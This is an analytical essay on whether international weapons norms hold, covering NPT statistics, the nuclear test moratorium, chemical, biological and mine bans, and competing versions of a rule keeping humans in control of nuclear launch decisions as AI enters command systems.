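Statistical studies of the NPT also face the selection objection, and the early ones reached different conclusions. Of the 13 that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they tried to remove selection bias by comparing similar states.

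They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, based on what is known about it. They then matched members with similar non-members. Suppose two countries in 1975 have comparable industries and rivals, and the model gives each a 60 per cent chance of being a member, but only one has joined. If the non-member pursues nuclear weapons and the member doesn't, the difference is harder to attribute to their circumstances. Matching avoids comparing a peaceful country with no enemies to one like Pakistan.

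After the matching, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If these were the chances of starting a programme, and each year were independent, about half of the countries outside the treaty would start one within a decade, compared with about a tenth of its members.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers often disagree about when they began, and there have been so few programmes that recoding one or two can change the result. The more serious problem is that the model can match countries only on what outsiders know about them, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong incentive to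 look like one that doesn't.

If the treaty had no effect and only governments that secretly wanted the bomb ever pursued it, this hidden difference would have to be large. Such governments would have to be almost six times as common among non-members as among the members matched to them. That is a big gap to remain after matching, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggest that only a large hidden bias could reverse their finding. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, although the exact figures are less certain.

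The CSIS essay also describes countries where one government joins the treaty sincerely and a later one regrets it. The later government may find it difficult to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. A promise that was easy to make would then have become a real constraint. The example also shows why the study's estimate doesn't isolate the norm's effect. The study measures the combined effect of inspections, the risk of punishment and the expectation of proper conduct, all of which come with membership.

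### A testing norm without a treaty in force

The norm against nuclear testing is easier to separate from legal obligation, because the treaty behind it has never taken effect. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions but cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states are now parties and that nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

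States have nevertheless behaved largely as if the treaty were in force. They have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past thirty years. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan stopped after 1998, and in October 2026 India repeated its voluntary promise not to test (News India Times, 2026). North Korea's last test was on 3 September 2017. By January 2026, the pause since then had become the longest of the nuclear age, according to *Good news* (Lendon, 2026).

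The pause in testing is weaker evidence that the norm restrains the United States and Russia, because they have other reasons not to test. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and Russia, including the Soviet period, 715, so both have extensive data and can check their weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They also have reason to keep less experienced countries from catching up. China has tested only 45 times and is building new weapons, so it has more to gain from testing. India, with three tests by the same count, has not tested since 1998, even though it is outside the treaty and most sanctions have ended. Its restraint is probably the best evidence that the norm has some force of its own.

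A monitoring network helps make the norm against testing credible. Its stations record ground vibrations, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six North Korean tests. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, and the network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but weapon designers can still learn from smaller tests.

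### Threats to resume testing

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023. It said it wanted the same status as the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and that it would not test unless the United States did. Russian officials blame Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia still belongs to the monitoring system, so the withdrawal had little practical effect, but it removed one of the legal steps a Russian government would have had to take before testing.

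The United States then put the norm under more direct pressure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was ambiguous. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, so some listeners thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary didn't clarify the order. A week later Putin told his officials to prepare for tests.

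Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official in charge of arms control, clarified the American position in February 2026. Yeaw said the United States was ready to match small secret tests by China and Russia, but he ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. His main evidence of Chinese testing was a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020, which he said was almost certainly an explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the accusation "outright lies". Researchers at CSIS found no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but acknowledged that they could have missed a small one.

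The game in the earlier discussion of hidden violations had no false alarms, but in this case nobody can prove whether the alarm was false. The norm could collapse either way. If China did test, it has already broken the norm in secret, and if it didn't, the United States may break the norm in response to a test that never happened. Yeaw's argument is still a sign that the norm exists, because he presented an American test as a response to other countries' violations and didn't claim that testing was acceptable in itself.

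By December 2026 neither the United States nor Russia had announced an explosive test. In May the United States, Britain and France jointly supported better methods of detecting explosions of any size. Better detection would address Yeaw's stated worry more directly than a test in Nevada, which would provide no evidence about what happened in China in 2020.

### Arms control and the 2026 review conference

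The disarmament side of the NPT bargain has weakened more than the ban on new nuclear states. The New START limits on Russian and American forces lapsed in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to them for another year, but Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. Russia and the United States own about 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, so other members have some reason to think the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states are no longer trying to keep their promise to pursue disarmament. The leaders' November declaration in Shenzhen promised talks on nuclear risks but no cuts.

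The members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they can adopt a final document only if everyone agrees. They last adopted one in 2010. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. In May 2026 the members again failed to agree on a document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

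This time the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites was no longer in the text. The president of the conference, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never put the document to the members. He had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility after another failure, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime".

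The text that failed was already weak. The five nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific commitments, and the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators removed or softened, including those on no first use, a successor to New START and the urgency of disarmament. The draft also lost a reference to human control over nuclear weapons. But the majority defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test-ban treaty.

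Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded the members that a missing document doesn't release anyone from the NPT. The quarrel over Iran didn't show that states now accept new nuclear powers either. Iran denied seeking a bomb rather than claiming a right to one, which is how a government behaves when it expects others to condemn the act. The idea that the five recognised powers owe something in return has been more clearly damaged. In October 2026 a UN committee called on them to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate on disarmament. Jiji Press (2026) reports that 150 countries voted for the resolution, China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

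According to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the treaty has strong support in words but weak follow-through. If that continues, the non-nuclear states may well stay in the treaty but become less willing to accept tougher inspections or punish violators.

### What the attacks on Iran teach

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran was a member of the NPT and had no nuclear weapons, but it had enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactors needed, and inspectors had found that it was breaking its safeguards obligations. The American delegate in New York described Iran as "a prolific Treaty violator". Iran answered that two nuclear-armed states had attacked facilities that were under international inspection. Both descriptions are largely accurate, and governments will draw different lessons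 depending on which they think matters more.

Leaders who are worried about their own survival may conclude that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous. North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been invaded. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow its leader. Russia invaded Ukraine despite having promised to respect its borders when Ukraine gave up its Soviet weapons. These cases don't prove that nuclear weapons would have prevented either attack. Ukraine couldn't have used its inherited weapons without a lot more work, and Libya had never come close to having any.

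The opposite lesson is that approaching the bomb is dangerous. Japan, Sweden and Brazil all have advanced nuclear industries but do not seek weapons, and nobody has attacked their nuclear plants. For a government with no weapons programme, the attacks on Iran are a warning against starting one. They are least reassuring for a government already partway to a weapon, because stopping may not protect it and continuing openly may provoke an attack. Such a government would be tempted to finish quickly and in secret.

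The attacks also made it harder to find out whether Iran is doing that, because inspectors have since lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. The attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also reduced the information available about whether Iran still intends to build one. Iran remains in the NPT for now, but other governments can see that membership did not protect it from attack and that refusing to admit inspectors has left its enemies uncertain about its nuclear program.

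## Conditions under which weapons norms held or failed

Other governments lost track of Iran's uranium only after Iran shut out inspectors. The treaty banning biological weapons has never had inspectors, so a state can run a secret programme without taking that step. The treaty has relied on its members' intentions for half a century, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Norms against gas, submarine attacks, bombing, mines and anti-satellite tests have also had mixed results, and comparing them helps show what a norm needs in order to hold.

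### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

Governments accepted this weak arrangement because they did not expect to need the weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. British analysts thought germ warfare would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", and an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own side. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that the major powers signed without inspections because a violation would not have critically threatened their security.

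The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

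*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) attributes the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to catch Soviet violations to its lack of verification. Inspections would have helped, though perhaps not much, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because it might have exposed companies' secrets.

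The lack of inspections also hurt members that complied with the treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still running a secret programme of their own. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had no good way to prove it. The treaty gave outsiders no means of determining that the Soviet Union was violating it and the United States was not.

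### Chemical weapons

At The Hague in 1899, governments banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. Germany got around the ban in 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) uses this loophole to show how hard it is to write rules for new weapons. By 1918 both sides were using gas routinely. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it.

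Many people expected gas to be used in the Second World War. Britain issued masks to its civilians, and both sides in Europe built up stocks, yet neither used gas against the other in battle. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but one of its leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Governments showed less restraint towards victims who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia, Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered people with gas in extermination camps.

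Fear of retaliation does not explain every decision not to use gas. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue in *The Culture of National Security* (1996) that armies also refrained from using it against opponents who could not have responded in kind, such as the French in Indochina and the Americans against Japan in the Second World War. In May 1945 General George Marshall suggested using gas on Japanese soldiers fighting from caves and tunnels, but the United States never did.

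The example has some weaknesses. Until Germany surrendered that month, an American gas attack in the Pacific might have started gas warfare in Europe, and the American forces facing Japan were also poorly supplied with gas. Fear of retaliation is still a poor explanation for American restraint in the last three months of the war, when Germany had surrendered and Japan could do little in reply.

Iraq openly broke the norm against chemical weapons by using gas against Iranian troops from 1983. In March 1988, its aircraft killed up to 5,000 people in a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. UN investigators confirmed the use of gas against Iran, but governments that wanted Iraq to hold out against Iran did very little about it. The attacks added to the pressure for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It bans possession as well as use, and its inspectors can visit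 any of its 193 members.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus that August killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later used chlorine and sarin again. Scharre and Lamberth write that President Bashar al-Assad used gas "without fear of retribution", which is a little too strong, because American missiles hit Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 and the convention's other members suspended some of Syria's rights. But these were small penalties for a government fighting for its survival. Assad always denied using gas, so he evidently used it knowing that other governments thought it was wrong.

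### Submarines, bombing and military culture

The rules on submarines were more detailed than the ban on gas. Under treaties of 1930 and 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Germany accepted the rules in 1936. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany, in September 1939, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, apparently by mistake, and killed more than 100 people. Germany loosened its orders over the following months, and by August 1940 its submarines were attacking ships around Britain without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

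Submarines were required to warn merchant ships before attacking and to rescue the people aboard. Scharre and Lamberth think these rules failed because navies could not follow them in practice. Submarines depend on hiding, and an armed merchant ship could sink one that surfaced to give a warning. Submarines also had no room for survivors.

Governments had not agreed on comparable rules for bombing. Some strategists argued that bombing cities would be humane because it would end wars quickly. German aircraft bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, but Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind. In August 1940, German crews hit central London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin. Within weeks, both air forces were attacking cities deliberately.

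There were accidents with gas too. In September 1939 a Polish mustard-gas mine injured German soldiers, but Germany did not retaliate with gas. Restraint survived this accident, unlike those in the other two cases. In 1997 the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the three norms to find out whether the strongest had produced the most restraint.

Legro measured a norm's strength by its specificity (how precisely it defines what states may do), its durability (how long it has lasted and how well it has withstood violations) and its concordance (how widely governments accept it). By these measures the submarine rules were the strongest of the three, followed by the ban on gas and then the rules on bombing. The submarine rules were precise, they built on much older law about stopping ships at sea, and all the main naval powers had accepted them. The ban on gas was simple, but the United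 States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had faced little punishment for breaking it in Ethiopia.

The submarine rules were the strongest of these norms, but they collapsed early in the war, while the weaker norm against gas held. Legro found that organisational culture, meaning a military's settled ideas about how to fight, predicted restraint better than the strength of a norm did. Germany's submarine force had prepared to attack merchant shipping, whereas the British navy thought of submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet and was slower to drop the rules. The Royal Air Force had based its case for remaining an independent service on long-range bombing. Most armies disliked gas because it slowed their own troops and did not fit their plans for a war of movement.

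This is good evidence that an international norm can fail if the people who must follow it have trained to do the opposite, but weaker evidence that norms are unimportant. Soldiers disliked gas partly because of the First World War, so the norm and the culture may have had the same origin. Culture also does not explain every decision. American submarine crews had trained mainly to attack warships, but on the first day of the war with Japan their navy ordered them to attack merchant ships.

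### Anti-personnel mines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It has no standing body of inspectors. Members report on the destruction of their stocks, and a coalition of campaigners publishes an annual survey, the *Landmine Monitor*.

The harm from landmines is easy to see. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the latest survey counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria had 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Together, these two countries accounted for just over half of the total, and neither belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty.

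China, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but Russia's western neighbours did. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012. All five joined at a time when giving up mines seemed to carry little risk, before Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014.

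Poland and the three Baltic states changed their minds about the landmine ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Their defence ministers said that their forces needed "flexibility". Human Rights Watch argues in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) that any military advantage would be marginal and that the harm to civilians would far outweigh it. But Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, which gave military planners a recent reason to disagree.

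The Baltic states' withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, the first in its history, took effect in December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls them the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

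A member that is at war when it gives notice of withdrawal cannot leave the landmine ban treaty until the fighting ends, so Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty instead. It has since made and used mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones. The norm had also influenced the United States, which is not a member, but in 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

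The president of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention said that Poland's decision to leave could reverse nearly three decades of progress. The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon recently joined during a conflict. The five states that left gave six months' notice and did not cheat. The norm affected how they left, but it couldn't keep them in the treaty once they wanted mines again.

### Anti-satellite tests

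A missile that destroys a satellite leaves fragments that can threaten any country's spacecraft for years. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in 2008, as did India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. The crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter after the Russian test.

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests. More than 30 other countries made the same pledge, and in December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution supporting it. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

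The norm against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles should in some ways be easy to keep. Other countries can see the launch and track the debris, which threatens the satellites of the country that made it. A military can also test a missile by aiming at an empty point in space. For the same reasons, the pledge not to conduct these tests is weak evidence that norms restrain states. The United States had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and most of the others that made the pledge had no such missile to test. The other three countries that have one have not yet made the pledge.

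The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon repeatedly between 1968 and 1982, and an American fighter aircraft destroyed a satellite in 1985, so Scharre and Lamberth overstate Cold War restraint when they say that the superpowers tacitly refrained from pursuing such weapons. After the 1985 test, Congress barred further American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also held back. Real restraint followed, but on the American side it came as much from Congress's control of the budget as from any understanding with Moscow.

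### Scharre and Lamberth's criteria

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present. They concluded that success depends on whether states want a restriction (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility).

A weapon's desirability depends on its military value weighed against how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, cannot spare civilians, or threatens to upset the political order. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas but also far more useful, so the states that have them have kept them. Gas has some military value because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks and protective clothing, so states have given up some weapons that would have been useful to them.

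The feasibility of a weapons ban depends on whether the line is clear, whether forces can stay within it in practice, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to cooperate. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently does well on most of these. It is narrow and still allows "dazzlers", which blind soldiers temporarily and are almost as useful in battle. Scharre and Lamberth admit it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed, but the ban has held.

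They also find that complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the rules on submarines. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War but have kept to informal ones, such as the Australia Group's limits on exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons.

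These criteria are sensible, but Scharre and Lamberth drew them from cases whose outcomes they already knew. In 2022 they counted the mine ban among the largely successful complete bans, but members began to leave three years later. They also suggest that one ban makes the next one easier, as the mine ban probably did for the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Withdrawals may spread similarly. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention took effect in March 2025, nine months before it left the mine ban, according to an article on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service.

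### Do major powers give up weapons they cannot replace?

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager are more pessimistic. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, they claim that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Three cases look like exceptions to the tendency of states to keep weapons they consider useful. The major powers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, but few planners thought they would be useful there, and the treaty did not limit their development. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences that would not have worked well enough to change the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology looked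 more promising.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles also fits the claim, since both superpowers still had plenty of missiles on submarines and aircraft, and longer-range ones on land.

The best counterexample is probably the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and the five leading navies agreed to scrap many of theirs and build almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty limited the number and size of battleships but did not ban them. Navies shifted money to cruisers and aircraft carriers, and the limits ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty shows that major powers can limit an important weapon for a while, but not that they will give one up.

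The claim is therefore hard to refute, partly because of how it is worded. Almost every weapon has some substitute, and a sceptic can always say that a weapon a government gave up wasn't powerful enough to matter. A fairer test would rate a weapon's value from what military planners wrote about it before their government accepted the limit.

The claim also covers only the development of weapons, and states have accepted stricter limits on their use. In 1945 the United States did not use gas against soldiers in caves, though it had no equally good way of attacking them. It also lost the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons.

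### Seven conditions

These cases suggest seven conditions that help a norm hold. The cases are too few to test each condition separately, and several conditions usually occurred together, so any judgement about which are necessary is tentative.

1. A clear line. Soldiers could easily tell gas from no gas, but air forces had no agreed rule about what they could bomb in a city. A clear line is probably necessary for conduct in war. Two governments can manage more complicated rules in peacetime, as the superpowers did in their missile treaties.

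2. Visible and attributable violations. The Soviet Union's secret biological programme shows what can happen without them. They are necessary if a government complies only because it fears how others will react. A government that does not want the weapon may comply anyway, as the United States did after 1969.

3. An expected loss from reciprocal violation. Germany did not use gas against armies that could reply with it, and Italy used it in Ethiopia, which could not. Fear of a reply in kind is a great help in wartime. It doesn't seem to be strictly necessary, since the United States had little reason to fear Japanese gas in the summer of 1945.

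4. A limited or replaceable benefit. Armies could do without blinding lasers because dazzlers did much the same job, but a submarine that obeyed the rules lost most of its value. This condition has the best claim to be necessary. None of the norms in this group restrained a government for long once it believed that it needed the weapon to win or survive.

5. Acceptance by the states that matter. Russia never accepted the mine ban, and its neighbours left when they felt threatened. Acceptance by a feared rival seems necessary in a crisis, although the ban lasted for years without Russia while its neighbours felt safe.

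6. Anchoring in domestic institutions. Armies that had not planned to fight with gas found it easier to do without it, and Congress stopped American anti-satellite tests. Institutions can also work against a norm, as Biopreparat did. This condition usually only helps, but it matters much more when the detection probability in the earlier formula is close to zero and fear of a rival's reaction has little effect.

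7. Stigma, often born of visible harm. Gas casualties from the First World War and people who had lost limbs to mines made both weapons look shameful. Visible harm isn't essential, because states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Stigma helps a norm to spread and gives violators a reason to lie, but it did not stop Iraq or Syria from using gas.

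## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

A rule that only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons draws a clearer line than the rules on bombing cities did. It also seems to require little of governments, since few leaders can want a machine to start a nuclear war. But outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell whether a government had broken it. The line is also not completely clear, because by the time a president decides, software may have detected the attack, identified the attacker and drawn up the options. Governments have described the rule in at least four ways since 2022, and the differences affect how much of this software it covers.

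### Four versions of the rule

In July 2022, in a joint paper for that year's NPT review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Taken literally, "informing" extends the promise to radar warnings and intelligence reports. Congress later made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action.

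The second version is narrower because it covers only the decision itself, not the work that leads up to it. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

A broader but vaguer version followed the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

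A nuclear strike is a major military action, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted. But a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer passes on an order written by a machine.

China has confirmed only part of Bessent's account. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a statement about AI in general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

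Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimum limits on AI but had not discussed definitions, 張 reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or who would check it, and they still have to settle which actions count as "major", according to TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent pour empêcher l'IA de prendre seule*. For now, the 2024 statement is better evidence of a shared expectation, because both governments affirmed the same words.

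The fourth version comes from the UN General Assembly, which voted on the subject in December 2025.

| Version | What it covers | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Control and be involved |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Control and oversee |
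| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | "Major military actions" | Be involved |

### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that states keep human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not these include AI. The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico proposed it, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

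The Assembly also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out these policies, as far as national security allows, and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures. It warned that AI could leave less time for decisions, give misleading answers, be compromised by intruders, or carry biases from its training data.

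None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

At least four of these nuclear-armed states had already endorsed some version of the principle. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise their reasons for withholding support:

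- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command and control. China's reasoning was similar.
- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond command and control, and overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in running these systems and in what they disclose.

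The scope of the text may also have been a reason, since a government that uses AI to sort satellite images could sincerely endorse human control over the launch decision and still hesitate to promise human control over every system involved. The choice of forum probably mattered too. The United States said it opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

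Some states without nuclear weapons had doubts too. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not deal with what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons. It also thought that one passage confused the general risks of digital systems with those of AI. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which had "turned their back" on it anyway. *(Egypt's delegate was speaking before the full Assembly voted.)*

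In *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by disarmament campaigners, Bjertén and Varella (2025) read the votes of the nuclear-armed states as a sign of "grave danger". That may be too pessimistic. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the excuses governments make, and none of the excuses these states gave includes the claim that a machine may order a nuclear strike. The votes are clearer evidence that these states do not want to answer to other countries for how they run their command systems.

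The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. On 19 October, India told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times. India had abstained on the resolution ten months earlier, so it too has endorsed the principle without supporting the resolution.

### What a human decision leaves open

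Suppose a country's satellites report missiles approaching its capital. Five things then have to happen before it can retaliate, and software could do much of the work in most of them:

1. A warning system works out whether the signals come from missiles, and how many there are.
2. Intelligence analysts estimate who launched them and why.
3. Planners draw up possible responses and predict the results of each.
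4. The president chooses one.
5. Communications networks carry the order to the crews, who launch.

The Biden–Xi wording covers only the fourth step. A country could automate the first three and still keep to it.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov had no authority to order a launch, so a rule requiring human control over only the launch decision would still have allowed a machine to replace him in assessing the warning.

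Even a highly accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would face about 10 real attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. An officer who knew only that the system caught 99 per cent of attacks might trust its alarms far too much.

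Nobody can measure these rates well for a nuclear attack. Mennesson and Harjani point out that there is little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, and that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignored certain threats, and this might stay hidden until a crisis.

Time pressure makes mistakes harder to catch. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. After the military has confirmed the warning and briefed the president, there may be ten minutes or less to decide. AI that confirmed or dismissed a warning five minutes sooner would give the president five more minutes to think, which is a fair argument against banning AI from early warning altogether. But armed forces may instead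 use the time they save to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought AI to outpace their adversaries' decisions.

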